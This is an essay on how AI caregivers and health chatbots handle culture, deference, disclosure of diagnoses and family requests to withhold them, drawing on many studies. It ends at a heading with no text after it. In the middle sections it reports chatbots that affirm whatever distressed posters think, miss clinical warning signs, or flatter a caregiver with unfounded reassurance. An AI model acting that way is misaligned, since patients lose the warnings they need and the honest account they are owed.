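Silence is easy to misread. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly for India and Britain. Some treated a long silence from a user as a sign that the device had overstepped. "Sometimes extended silence says more than feedback forms," one of them said. The study didn't interview users, so it can't show whether this interpretation is right. A silent patient may be offended, but she may also be thinking or asleep, or she may have fallen. The device can drop a song suggestion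 if she doesn't answer, but if it has just told her not to take a tablet, it needs to make sure she heard.

People use euphemisms to talk about death and sex, and these work only when both people know what they stand for. English-speaking doctors use many too. "We'd like to keep you comfortable" can mean that they are giving up on a cure, but a patient who learned English as an adult may take it as an offer to make the bed more comfortable.

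Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, studied the development of a chatbot for reproductive health, which taboos make hard to discuss. The title, a mixture of Hindi and English, means "Does family planning happen after marriage?" "Family planning" is a polite name for contraception, and someone who has heard only that name could easily think contraception is just for married couples. A chatbot can keep the phrase and add one plain sentence explaining that contraception prevents pregnancy.

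Judging whether such an answer is clear takes some local knowledge. *Beyond the Rubric* describes a sexual-health chatbot for an underserved community in India, tested on 330 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI. The automatic grader consistently gave the chatbot's answers low marks, but trained annotators and public health experts found many of them medically accurate and appropriate for the culture. A developer who relied only on the grader might have made the chatbot sound more American, thinking this would improve it.

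### One warning in two versions

Suppose Mrs Lin starts taking a tablet for gout and gets a rash. With some gout medicines, a rash can be the start of a dangerous reaction. A direct assistant tells her, "Stop taking this tablet and call the clinic today."

A deferential assistant tells her, "Mrs Lin, forgive me for interrupting. Please don't take any more of this tablet. The rash may be a reaction to it, and the clinic needs to hear from you today. Shall I ring them for you now?"

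She learns from both versions which tablet to stop taking, whom to call and by when. The deferential version also gives her the reason. Its deference is only in the title, the apology and the offer to ring, which don't change the instruction.

A third version reads: "Some people find that this tablet doesn't quite agree with them. If it isn't too much trouble, the clinic is always glad to hear from you." This sounds kind and may all be true, but it doesn't tell Mrs Lin not to take the next tablet. She could listen carefully, thank the assistant, and take it at bedtime.

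It is harder to tell from the wording alone whether she would act as quickly on the deferential version as on the direct one. The deferential version takes about ten seconds longer to say, which doesn't matter for a rash but would for a pan on fire. "Please" might also make the instruction sound optional. But the offer to ring might get the call made sooner, and she might resent the direct version enough to ignore it. A developer could test this by randomly giving people one version or the other, asking them to explain what they had been told to do, and timing how long they took to do it.

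Pushy machines do seem to have a downside. In AlphaGalileo's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn*, Doris Dippold, who studied a booking chatbot at a London surgery, argues that patients who find a chatbot pushy may disengage and be lost to the health service altogether. Her argument is a reason to be courteous, but it doesn't show how many patients leave.

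There is also some evidence that the wording people like best isn't the most helpful. For *Designing with Culture*, 61 ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, compared a chatbot's advice in four framings. They liked the narrative framing best, but it encouraged them to rely on the chatbot uncritically. They least liked the framing that appealed to authority, but it did more to help them follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. Patients might be more vulnerable to this effect than health workers, because they can do little to check a chatbot's advice and have to judge it by how it sounds, as *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* points out.

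A friendly metaphor can also add a medical claim. *HealthAlign-Agents* (Yavary, 2025) gives this example of advice for a new mother: "Your body is recovering its strength after giving so much energy." The word "recovering" is a prognosis, although Yavary describes the adapted advice as the same medical facts in a more supportive tone. If the woman is exhausted because she is anaemic or has an infection, the sentence is false, and she may delay seeking care because of it.

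### Where indirectness becomes concealment

Indirectness becomes concealment when the patient can no longer work out what she needs to know. This depends on the patient, not on how subtle the words are. In Japanese, *sore wa chotto*, literally "that's a little…", is a clear way to say no, but most people hearing the literal English would think the sentence was unfinished. Mrs Lin, who is 76, tired and hard of hearing, might miss a hint she would have caught at 50.

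Whether softening changes a message depends on what the listener understands, not on what the speaker meant. One of the designers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed described softening the announcement that a device is recording, so that it wouldn't interrupt a conversation: "We follow GDPR but soften the tone; ethics should still feel polite." (GDPR is the European privacy law.) That seems fine as long as people still notice the announcement. But if it becomes quiet enough to miss, people who miss it won't know they are being recorded, even though the company has followed the law. The teams' usual compromise is a small permanent cue with an explanation on request. This works for people who know what the cue means, but others have no reason to ask for the explanation.

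So the caregiver should be able to check that the patient has understood. After the gout warning, it can ask Mrs Lin what she is going to do about the tablet, perhaps adding that it is checking whether it explained the warning properly, which puts any blame on the machine. If she can't say, the caregiver should repeat the warning more plainly, and more plainly again if she still can't. It is much less obvious what she needs to know when her family wants a diagnosis withheld, and changing the tone doesn't resolve that question.

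A patient's politeness can also hide how they feel. In Brown and Levinson's terms, complaining of pain is a face-threatening act, because it asks a busy nurse to do something. A woman who answers "Not too bad, thank you" after an operation may be in agony, but an equally deferential caregiver will accept her answer and leave.

The caregiver can make pain easier to report without being rude. "Did the pain wake you last night?" is easier to answer truthfully than "Are you in pain?" because it asks for a fact rather than a complaint. The caregiver can also tell the patient, if it is true, that the nurse has asked to know about any pain, so that reporting it becomes a way to be helpful. A machine may have an advantage because she isn't taking its time away from anyone else. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study based on workshops in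 Latin America, mentions that patients may be more honest with computers, but the workshops didn't test this.

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports that changing a patient's way of speaking didn't alter the diagnosis in 115,200 paired calls, which is somewhat reassuring for patients who raise concerns timidly. But the paper also cites Omar and colleagues, who found that a patient's style did change a conversational agent's advice. Consistent diagnosis across speaking styles also doesn't help a woman who never mentions her pain.

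Some patients demand deference because of sex or caste. Hindi has three words for "you": the respectful *āp*, the less formal *tum*, and *tū*, which can be intimate or insulting. A man in Lucknow might ask his assistant to call him *āp* and to call the woman who bathes him *tū*, because of her caste. The assistant can readily agree to the first request, since calling him *āp* demeans nobody, but the second would require it to insult a woman who has to keep working in that room.

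The aide belongs to the same society as he does, and she presumably has views about what people call her. India's constitution also abolished untouchability. This weakens any objection that outsiders are imposing their own manners on him. The assistant should call them both *āp*, and accept that he may be annoyed or even switch it off.

A man who ignores medical warnings from a female voice is a harder case. Switching to a male voice indulges a prejudice, but the warning stays the same and there is no woman in the conversation to be slighted. The switch seems justified when the warning is urgent. If he demands that the assistant give warnings about his wife's tablets only to him, he is asking for more than a change of manner, because she might not get the warnings at all.

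### What happens when developers ask for a cultural style

The simplest way to adapt a chatbot to a user's culture is to instruct it to do so. Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*. Community partners wrote messages in Chinese that a Chinese American caring for a relative might send. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 answered each message with and without an opening instruction to consider the caregiver's Chinese background and use fitting "language, values, and communication styles". Then 36 people rated the replies without knowing how each one had been produced.

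With the instruction, GPT-4o's average score for cultural competence rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 7, and for empathy from 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5. Nineteen of the 36 liked its adapted replies best, and five preferred its ordinary ones. DeepSeek's improvements weren't statistically significant. The effect on everyday messages may be smaller, because the researchers kept only 45 of the 144 messages, chosen for their rich cultural content. For example, they dropped a complaint about getting a headache from hospital bills.

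Some raters disliked GPT-4o's ordinary replies for being "indirect" and taking too many words to get to the point, and praised the adapted ones for their concrete suggestions. A designer who assumed that Chinese users want things put delicately would have made the chatbot worse for these raters.

However, the instruction changed more than style. One message was from a woman facing a hard decision about her mother. GPT-4o's ordinary reply called the decision difficult and asked about her biggest concern. The adapted reply told her that her "filial piety" was clear and that whatever she decided would reflect her care for her mother. This is comforting, but the chatbot knew little about her and couldn't know whether it would be true of every choice she might make. The raters scored warmth and cultural fit, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone ended up better informed.

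In *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) found that a general instruction helps only a little. They collected 462 Reddit posts by people in distress from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish communities, and had three small open models reply. Telling a model to play someone from the poster's culture lowered its score for emotional support in 7 of 12 combinations of model and culture. Detailed counselling guidelines worked better, as did pointing out the cultural references in the post. Another model gave these scores, and its rankings for cultural awareness correlated only weakly with people's rankings, and negatively on German posts.

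Two psychologists also compared some of the models' replies with replies from people on Reddit. For 80 per cent of the models' replies and 28 per cent of the human ones, they mostly agreed that the reply wouldn't add to the poster's distress, though anonymous commenters are a low standard for comparison. They also noticed that the models tended to affirm whatever the poster thought and could miss clinical warning signs. Such a reply might please the patient, her family and a panel of raters but leave out what she needed to hear.

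*Care Is Not a Style Transfer Task* (2026) found a similar gap in a Spanish-language chatbot for people with tuberculosis. Experts rated it highly on the usual measures, including accuracy, safety and language quality. But in written comments, they criticized it for giving advice before finding out what was wrong, reading too much distress into messages, using language that patients would find hard to follow, and making impractical suggestions. The experts reviewed only one system, so their comments can't show how common these faults are, but they do show that a chatbot can score highly despite them.

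Some developers have started to build in the missing step. *Assessment-Before-Intervention* describes a chatbot for relatives of people with dementia that decides when to ask a clarifying question before giving advice. Asking first would suit a tuberculosis patient who says he is ashamed to collect his medicine, since he might fear his neighbours, his employer or the nurse. But a patient who says his eyes have turned yellow needs to hear at once, before any questions, that he should stop taking his tuberculosis drugs and call the clinic, because the drugs can damage the liver.

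## Autonomy: when the patient wants someone else to decide

Suppose the assistant asks Mrs Lin how much she wants to hear about her biopsy, and she answers, "Ask my son." Her answer changes the case a good deal, because until now only her son wanted the assistant to keep quiet.

Her answer may mean that she wants him to make the decisions, or only that she wants him to hear the news first and explain it to her. She may also think he has the letter from the hospital, or she may be tired. If she does want him to decide, an assistant that is supposed to respect her right to run her own life has to work out whether doing as she asks respects that right or helps her give it up.

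### Autonomy is not independence

Autonomy means governing oneself by acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. In medicine, it is treated as a right. Blackhall and colleagues describe it as the right to make informed decisions about one's own care, and infer that doctors should tell patients the truth and let them choose.

Independence means managing without other people's help. A woman who needs an aide to wash and dress her isn't independent, but she is autonomous if she decides when she washes and what she wears. Another woman might be independent, living alone and paying her own bills, yet have little autonomy in her medical care because she is afraid of her brother and agrees to every treatment he suggests.

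Feminist philosophers were once suspicious of autonomy because it seemed to idealize the self-made man who needs nobody. Later work, including *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, tried to keep autonomy without that ideal. *Relational autonomy* is the view that people form and exercise their own choices through their relationships. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Stoljar quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's remark that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships". People learn to make up their minds from parents, teachers and friends, and they often care how a decision will affect those people. If Mrs Lin turns down chemotherapy partly to spare her son a year of driving her to hospital, the decision can still be her own.

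Relational autonomy is about how the patient comes to choose. It doesn't make her son's choice hers, so it doesn't justify a relative deciding without her agreement.

### The argument for following her

The case for doing what Mrs Lin says is that a competent person may choose how decisions about her are made, including by handing them to a relative. A caregiver that follows her delegation therefore respects her autonomy.

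The first premise is hard to deny, because competent patients already have a larger power. Mrs Lin may refuse chemotherapy altogether, so it would be strange if she couldn't let her son choose it for her. The second premise fits how people behave. *The Ethics of Truth-Telling in Health-Care Settings* describes an elderly woman who asks the doctor to discuss her blood tests with her daughter, and the paper treats this request as an exercise of her right to decide.

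*Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* (2012) uses the term "voluntary diminished autonomy" to describe a patient who chooses to know less or to leave decisions to others. Her choice is autonomous, but it leaves her less able to make informed decisions afterwards. This seems acceptable as long as she can change her mind. Respect for autonomy wouldn't support letting her permanently sign away every future medical decision, because she would then have no say even if her wishes changed.

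### She may be under pressure

If a patient says "ask my son" because her son has pushed her to, she hasn't made that choice herself. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* shows how hard this can be to detect. The family of Mrs K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer, tell the oncologist that in their culture her husband receives the information and decides with his rabbi what she should know. But when her family are out of the room, she repeatedly tells a junior doctor that she wants to know what is happening to her.

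The article then describes a version of the case in which her husband says he will feel betrayed if she doesn't trust him to talk to the doctors, and she cancels her meeting with the oncologist. She may be acting out of loyalty or giving in to a threat. The article distinguishes coercion from legitimate persuasion by the presence of a threat, but acknowledges that in some families the threat is only implied. It recommends that the doctors discuss with her how she made the decision.

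Mrs Lin's son pays for the assistant, and she may rely on him for much else. Her dependence alone doesn't make her answer worthless, since nearly everyone who is ill depends on somebody, but it is a reason for the assistant to ask her when he isn't there. The assistant should also offer her more than a choice between knowing and not knowing. The article suggests four options: explain the results to the patient, explain them to her with her family present, tell the family first and then her, or tell the family and let them decide what she hears. The middle two are useful for a woman under mild pressure because she can learn her diagnosis without excluding her son.

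### She can't waive what she doesn't know exists

The objection is that a patient can't hand over a decision without knowing what the decision is. Mrs Lin might say "ask my son" because she thinks the biopsy was routine. If she knew she had cancer and had to choose between two operations, she might want to choose for herself.

But people can turn down a kind of information without knowing what it contains. Someone who doesn't want to know the sex of her baby understands what she is declining. Mrs Lin would need to understand that the biopsy could find something serious, that decisions about treatment might follow, and that her son might not pass everything on. The assistant can tell her this without revealing the result. *Patients' preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, a proposal for Saudi hospitals, similarly requires patients who give their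 family authority to understand that the family may delay or limit what they hear.

This reply works only if she does understand. Even then, according to *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication*, a patient who has declined the relevant facts can't give informed consent to treatment, and asking her to sign the usual form is inappropriate. She should instead sign a form saying that she was offered the information, received as much as she wanted, and entrusted the decision to a named person who knows the benefits, risks and alternatives.

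### A lifetime of deferring may shape what she wants

Even if nobody is pressuring Mrs Lin today, she may have learned long ago that her wishes matter less than those of the men in her family. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "Deferential Wife" who willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his job, and hardly forms interests of her own. If a woman like her says "ask my son", she may be saying it more because she was taught to defer than because she wants him to decide.

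Philosophers disagree about such women, as Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires real power over the important parts of one's life, so a woman without that power lacks autonomy even if she is content. Marilyn Friedman holds that a choice of subservience can be autonomous if it reflects what the woman cares about most deeply, though less so than a choice to reject subservience. Uma Narayan requires only that the person choosing be a normal adult who has no serious impairment and is not being literally coerced.

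Andrea Westlund suggests a test that a caregiver could almost use. She compares two women who both accept a subordinate place for religious reasons. One is willing to respond to challenges to her view, even if they don't convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund considers only the first autonomous, because she takes autonomy to be a matter of "answerability for the motives on which one acts". If Mrs Lin said, "He understands these doctors, and I lie awake for weeks if I know too much," she would be answering for her choice, whereas "It isn't for me to say" would be more worrying.

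Stoljar objects to this test because people who have absorbed an oppressive norm can often defend it with confidence. The test could also be unfair to someone who is shy, exhausted or unused to explaining herself to a machine. And a caregiver that questioned only the women who delegate would treat the wish to decide for oneself as needing no explanation, even though Mrs Lin's English neighbour learned her preferences too.

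Even if Mrs Lin's autonomy is diminished, it doesn't follow that the assistant should ignore her wishes, since that would replace her son's authority with the designers'. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that making autonomy depend on socially just conditions has perverse results when autonomy is also supposed to limit paternalism, because people who are already dominated would lose their protection against being overruled.

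The wife in Hill's example defers about everything, and the assistant may know enough about Mrs Lin to tell whether she does too. If she chose her own dentist, argues with her son about money and ignores his views on her diet, leaving her cancer treatment to him looks like a choice. If she defers on every subject, the assistant should be slower to take her answer as final and keep giving her chances to say something different.

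### Offering the truth

In 1993 the Canadian bioethicist Benjamin Freedman described an approach he called "offering truth", for patients whose families don't want them to know that they have cancer. The patient has a right to the truth but doesn't have to hear it, so the clinician finds out what she already understands about her illness and how much more she wants to know, and then tells her that much.

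With Mrs Lin, the assistant might first ask what the doctors have told her. It could then say that some people like to hear every detail, some prefer the main points, and others would rather their family dealt with it, and ask what she would like. If she wants the main points, the assistant or the doctor gives her those and asks whether she wants to hear more. This avoids both forcing the diagnosis on her and letting her son decide for her that she doesn't want it.

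The offer must be easy for her to accept. *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure* (Cochella and Pedersen, 2003) suggests that a doctor tell the patient that, according to her son, relatives generally handle medical information in her family, and then ask whether she wants this or would prefer to be more involved. This is honest about what the son has said, but a polite woman might find it hard to contradict her son to a doctor, so the question nudges her towards delegating. The doctor would probably get a more reliable answer by presenting several ordinary options without first mentioning her son.

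American professional guidance has changed greatly and now largely agrees with Freedman. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) reports that the American Medical Association's 1940 code told doctors to notify the patient's friends of dangerous developments, but didn't tell them to notify the patient. The Association's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when she can't decide. But it says doctors should honour her request not to receive certain information, or to give it to someone she names, if the request seems genuine. It also says they should encourage her to state her preferences before the information exists, if possible.

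When the Association adopted the rule about such requests, some doctors worried that it would conflict with courses that teach respect for other cultures' views on disclosure. Priscilla Ray, who chaired the Association's ethics council, replied, "We practice medicine in a particular culture in the United States" (American Medical News, 2006). The rule is more accommodating than her reply suggests, because it lets a patient choose the family-led arrangement. An ethics column in I.M. Matters (2008) takes a similar position on a woman whose sons don't want her to know that she is dying. It says the doctor should have asked her at the very beginning how she wanted information and decisions to be handled, and would have had to tell her the truth if she had said she wanted to know.

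Asking the patient is better than relying on the doctor's or the family's impression. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, one of roughly 300 patients would have left a cancer diagnosis to the family, but 13.6 per cent of the doctors thought their patients preferred that.

### Steps for an AI caregiver

An AI caregiver could put this into practice in five steps:

1. Ask her in private and in her own language. Private also means that her son can't read the answer in the app he pays for. Cochella and Pedersen advise doctors to use a professional translator, preferably one who isn't related to the patient. An assistant that speaks good Mandarin removes one reason for having her son in the room.
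2. Establish what she is delegating and to whom. Hearing results and choosing treatment are separate, and she might hand over one and keep the other. The person she names also has to agree, since her son may not want to carry the news alone.
3. Record what she said, in her own words, with the date and who was present. The clinic needs a copy, because a nurse who hasn't seen it may tell her everything on the phone. Her son shouldn't be able to edit it.
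4. Ask again when her condition changes. A 40-year-old cancer patient in *Culture sensitive care in oncology care settings in Jordan* sometimes wanted the doctor just to tell him what to do, but wanted to be involved when decisions were serious.
5. Let her take it back at any time, without giving a reason or getting her son's permission.

The timing of the question matters because the question itself can reveal the result. If the assistant asks about delegation only after a serious result, any patient who notices the pattern will know that she has one. Suppose that one biopsy in ten finds something serious. If the assistant asks every patient before the biopsy, being asked leaves a patient's chance of bad news at one in ten. Mrs Lin's assistant has missed the chance to ask beforehand. It can still ask her now, but she may guess why.

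A patient can take back a delegation simply by asking a question. If Mrs Lin leaves the results to her son in March and asks in April, "Is it cancer?", the assistant shouldn't treat her earlier choice as binding. It could remind her that she had wanted her son to handle the results and ask whether she would like to hear them now. If she says yes, she has changed her mind. The case is harder if a patient says in advance, "Even if I ask you later, don't tell me." She may know herself well, but if she is competent, asks again, confirms that she means it and still can't get an answer, she has lost control of her own delegation. Her present request should probably take priority.

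Delegation also doesn't cover everything the assistant might tell her. If one of her tablets gives her a dangerous rash while her son is asleep in another city, she needs the warning herself. Nor does her agreement not to hear a result allow the assistant to give her a false one. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on a severe brain cancer, says that patients may delegate both disclosure and decisions, but that doctors should explain to relatives that the medical team won't lie. Once she has delegated, the assistant can truthfully answer her questions about the result with "You asked me to leave that to your son."

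### How language models respond to stated preferences

An AI caregiver also has to act on what the patient has told it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 changed their medical recommendations when given a statement of what the patient wanted. The models advised a doctor on two cases based on American patients' records, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case came with one of twelve statements or none, and each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

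Two of the statements were about control. In one, the patient wanted to hear all the options and decide for herself. In the other, she trusted the doctor's judgement and wanted to be told what to do. This table converts some of Basu's results into points on the scale, ignoring the direction of the change:

| What the patient said she wanted | Average change, four models | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
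| To hear all options and decide | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| To be told what to do | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The safest option | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Quality of life over length of life | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The longest possible life | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The statements about control had the least effect, but this doesn't mean the models ignored them. A patient who wants to hear all her options hasn't asked for stronger or weaker treatment, and Basu expected no change in aggressiveness. GPT-5.2's changes of zero may be exactly right, and DeepSeek-R1's shift of 1.5 points is stranger. The number of options offered would be the natural thing to check, and the models had to report it, but Basu's measures of change use only the aggressiveness score.

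The models also reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any, and nearly always that these had influenced the recommendation. Their instructions told them to take preferences into account, so this is weak evidence that they did. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make it adjust more. (The text puts the average shifts at 3 to 7 per cent of the maximum. But it also gives them as 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, which is roughly 13 to 27 per cent and agrees with the study's own index.)

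The models' defaults may matter more when a patient delegates a decision. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its advice on the chest case 4 for aggressiveness, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2. Each model was rating a single answer of its own, so the gap is a rough estimate. Still, a patient who tells a chatbot "just tell me what to do" may get different treatment advice depending on which company's chatbot she uses. An AI caregiver should therefore be wary of deciding for her, and should instead help her choose a doctor or relative to do so.

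None of the twelve statements handed a decision to a relative, so the study can't show whether a model would follow "tell my daughter, not me". A developer could test this by putting such a statement in the record, adding a serious result, and having the patient and the daughter each ask about it. The developer could then have the patient withdraw the statement and see whether the model's answers change.

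### When a family shares the chatbot

So far this report has described a patient alone with the assistant, which may be unrealistic in many homes. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* reports on eight workshops held in 2024 with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. Participants made up stories about drawings of people discussing health, and in many of the stories the patient and family made decisions together.

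Family involvement can have little to do with delegation, as some of the examples show. A participant in Lima said that clinics turn away older people who come alone, and ask whether they have children. Nobody has asked those patients whether they want their children there. Women in Huancayo, in the Andes, described living with in-laws who saw no need to give birth in a health centre, and described husbands or in-laws who wouldn't let women go to the doctor. Professionals in the workshops said that patients may be less honest when they don't want relatives to find something out. These examples come from invented stories and discussions, so they show what participants found familiar, not how common it is.

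The paper suggests that a health chatbot may be talking to several members of a family at once, partly because households share devices. The researchers inferred this and didn't observe families using a chatbot, but it seems likely enough to plan for. It could also be useful. A daughter might remember the dose her mother has forgotten, and a patient doesn't have to repeat an explanation that the whole family has heard. The paper also cites a health worker in India who repeatedly messaged a pregnant woman's family to counter misinformation. The family eventually allowed her to follow the advice, and her haemoglobin rose within 12 days. Reaching the family helped her, though she shouldn't have needed their permission.

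A shared chatbot makes it harder to ask the patient privately who should decide. If Mrs Lin says "ask my son" while he is holding the phone, the assistant can't tell whether she would say the same without him. The family can use the assistant together for most things, but it can save this question until she is alone and keep her answer out of the shared chat history. If she still wants her son beside her, she can say so then. If the assistant can never reach her alone, it should treat the delegation as unconfirmed and ask her doctor or nurse to check with her at the next appointment.

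## Family authority: when relatives ask that the patient not be told

Suppose Mrs Lin has never said "ask my son" or anything like it. Her son tells the assistant not to mention the biopsy to her, and nobody has asked her what she wants. He is requesting *nondisclosure*, keeping a diagnosis or prognosis from a patient who can understand it.

His request would be routine in many Chinese hospitals. *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) describes *family-oriented informed consent*, in which relatives of a competent patient control what she is told and make the final decisions. The paper cites Chinese studies in which families signed 49 to 70 per cent of consent forms and patients signed 23 to 30 per cent. It cites another in which 77 of 124 cancer patients didn't know their diagnosis before chemotherapy.

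Some people defend keeping news from the patient on the grounds that the decision belongs to the family, and others on the grounds that the news would harm the patient. These arguments are independent. A family could have the authority to withhold harmless news, and if news were dangerous, a doctor might be the right person to withhold it, whatever the family thought.

### Fan's Confucian argument

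In *Truth Telling to the Patient* (2000), the philosopher Ruiping Fan defends the family's authority against Edmund Pellegrino, an American doctor and bioethicist. Pellegrino had argued that patients everywhere need the truth because nobody can choose autonomously if others withhold or falsify the facts. Fan agrees that every culture values truthfulness, but points out that cultures disagree about how much of the truth to tell, when, and to whom. Every culture also approves of some lies, and most people would lie to the Gestapo about a Jewish friend hidden in the house, so valuing truthfulness doesn't by itself settle what to tell a dying woman.

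Fan's positive argument can be set out in steps:

1. Each person is born into a family, grows up in it and lives inseparably from it. Confucians hold that Heaven arranged things this way and that the arrangement has moral weight.
2. The family is therefore the unit that governs itself, and it flourishes or suffers as a whole.
3. One member's illness is a problem for the whole family, and the others should take care of her. That includes listening to a doctor she doesn't know and signing the forms.
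4. Telling her directly isolates her from her family and burdens her with something the others should be carrying.
5. So the family should have the final authority, and must use it in her best interests.

Fan measures a patient's best interests by her culture's shared view of a good life, not by her own preferences. Fan sees little sense in a patient pressing for the truth except in special conditions. For example, she might need to know how long she has left so that she can rearrange something very important.

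The fourth step may puzzle readers who assume that information helps a patient. Researchers went back to some of the people in the Los Angeles survey to learn more about their attitudes. European and African Americans were more likely to describe truth-telling as empowering, because it lets the patient make choices. Korean and Mexican Americans were more likely to call it cruel, and even harmful. The groups also differed over what counts as "truth" and as "telling". If relatives show their love by dealing with an illness on the patient's behalf, a doctor who tells her directly may seem to be leaving her to face it alone.

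### Does the son speak for the family?

Even if the family should make the decision, Mrs Lin is part of the family, so it doesn't follow that the others may decide without her. Fan would probably reply that someone has to represent the family to the doctor, and that the others leave the patient out of the discussion for her own good. But Fan gives authority to "the entire family", and Mrs Lin's son may not have consulted anyone.

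Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, China, for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*. In one family, the eldest uncle refused to let anyone tell the grandmother. His youngest brother, who was paying most of her bills, agreed with him, and everybody else complied. In another family, someone wanted to tell their mother gradually, but the father wouldn't allow it. Seniority and money determined who decided, and neither is a good guide to what the patient needs.

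Filial piety can also make the family's interests diverge from the patient's. Li and Iong (2026), in *Who defines good and bad?*, describe it as a source of both devoted care and moral pressure. Children who choose palliative care may look unfilial to their relatives and neighbours, so they may push for aggressive treatment partly to protect the family's honour. The paper is a philosophical essay and doesn't measure how often this happens.

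Filial piety may even count against Mrs Lin's son. According to Li and Iong, it includes respecting and obeying parents. When a mother asks what her doctor found, obedience would seem to require an answer. Hu and colleagues add that Confucian ethics values righteousness and trustworthiness as well as harmony, and that concealment conflicts with both. Fan leaves open whether it matters if the patient is the head of the family.

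Fan also claims that most East Asian people don't think a patient should learn of a terminal illness. Evidence about cancer in general suggests that patients in China disagree. A meta-analysis that Hu and colleagues cite found that 89.6 per cent of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50 per cent of relatives chose to conceal it.

Suppose relatives guessed patients' wishes as well as possible, so that in every 100 families they concealed the diagnosis from all 10 patients who would rather not know. They would still be concealing it from 40 who wanted to know, so four in five concealments would go against the patient's wishes. The studies behind both averages varied a great deal, but even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to the families (80.7 per cent wanting to know and 32.8 per cent concealing), about two in five concealments would be unwanted.

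Fan could reply that the family should follow the culture's shared view of a good life, not the patient's preferences. But the preferences of nine in ten patients are surely some evidence of what their culture's view now is. Fan might then say that modern city-dwellers have absorbed Western ideas. Perhaps they have, but Mrs Lin comes from a modern city, and her assistant has to care for her rather than an ideal Confucian.

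Another defence is that Mrs Lin has already delegated the decision without saying so. *Requests to Withhold the Truth at the End of Life*, an essay on palliative care, states that in some ethnic groups "the delegation of authority is culturally implicit". That may be true of some patients, but *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* concludes from a large body of research that culture doesn't accurately predict what an individual wants to know, and that relatives are often wrong about it too. Even if Mrs Lin had implicitly left the decision to her son, her question to the assistant would be a reason to think she no longer wants to.

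### Does bad news harm patients?

The argument from harm assumes no special view of the family, only that the news would seriously harm the patient, that silence would prevent this harm, that her relatives can tell she is vulnerable to it, and that there is no gentler way to tell her.

Li and colleagues tested this argument by interviewing 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing in 2018. Participants often explained nondisclosure in terms of "psychological resilience", the capacity to bear bad news. They feared that a patient with too little of it would refuse treatment, stop cooperating with it or take her own life.

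Some had stories to support this. One man's uncle, whose doctors suspected stomach cancer, couldn't walk and hadn't eaten for days. A hospital in Tianjin found he had only gastritis, and as soon as he heard, he said he was hungry. A woman recalled that her grandfather went home from hospital, took to his bed and died within a month of his first consultation. The uncle's story is fairly good evidence that fear can stop someone eating. The grandfather's is weaker, because he had lost his appetite before he saw the doctor, and his illness could explain the rest.

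The professionals said that bad news rarely hastens death or leads to suicide. None of them reported a case in which telling a patient had endangered the patient's health, though one doctor wondered whether a patient's illness would have progressed more slowly if he hadn't known. Of the 13 patients, 12 described fear, shock, anger or similar feelings when they got bad news. Eight said they later came to accept their situation and the need for treatment. The news doesn't seem to have caused the collapse that relatives fear.

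Larger studies don't support the claim that telling patients harms them either. Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which telling patients that they had cancer didn't worsen their overall quality of life, and fully informed patients had considerably more vitality. Li and colleagues cite a study linking nondisclosure to shorter survival. These comparisons may make disclosure look better than it is, because relatives are more likely to withhold the diagnosis when the cancer is advanced, and those patients would do worse anyway. There is little evidence that disclosure shortens patients' lives, though it would be rash to conclude from these studies that it prolongs them.

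Relatives probably can't tell which patients would be unable to cope, either. When participants in Li and colleagues' study thought as caregivers, most in all three groups said that family control was better for patients. When they imagined being the patient, most wanted to be informed, because they thought they personally were strong enough. They can't nearly all be tougher than the people they care for, so they may be underestimating their relatives or overestimating themselves. One 74-year-old told the interviewer that her diagnosis hadn't frightened her, but her daughter said privately that her mother had been upset. Still, most patients described recovering from the shock, which suggests that underestimating others is the more common mistake.

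The study has an important gap because the researchers couldn't interview patients who still didn't know their diagnosis without risking revealing it. This leaves out anyone who was content not knowing. Three of the 13 patients had not been told the truth at first and learned it later. With only 13 patients, the study can show how silence does harm but not how common any of these experiences is.

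### What happened to patients who weren't told

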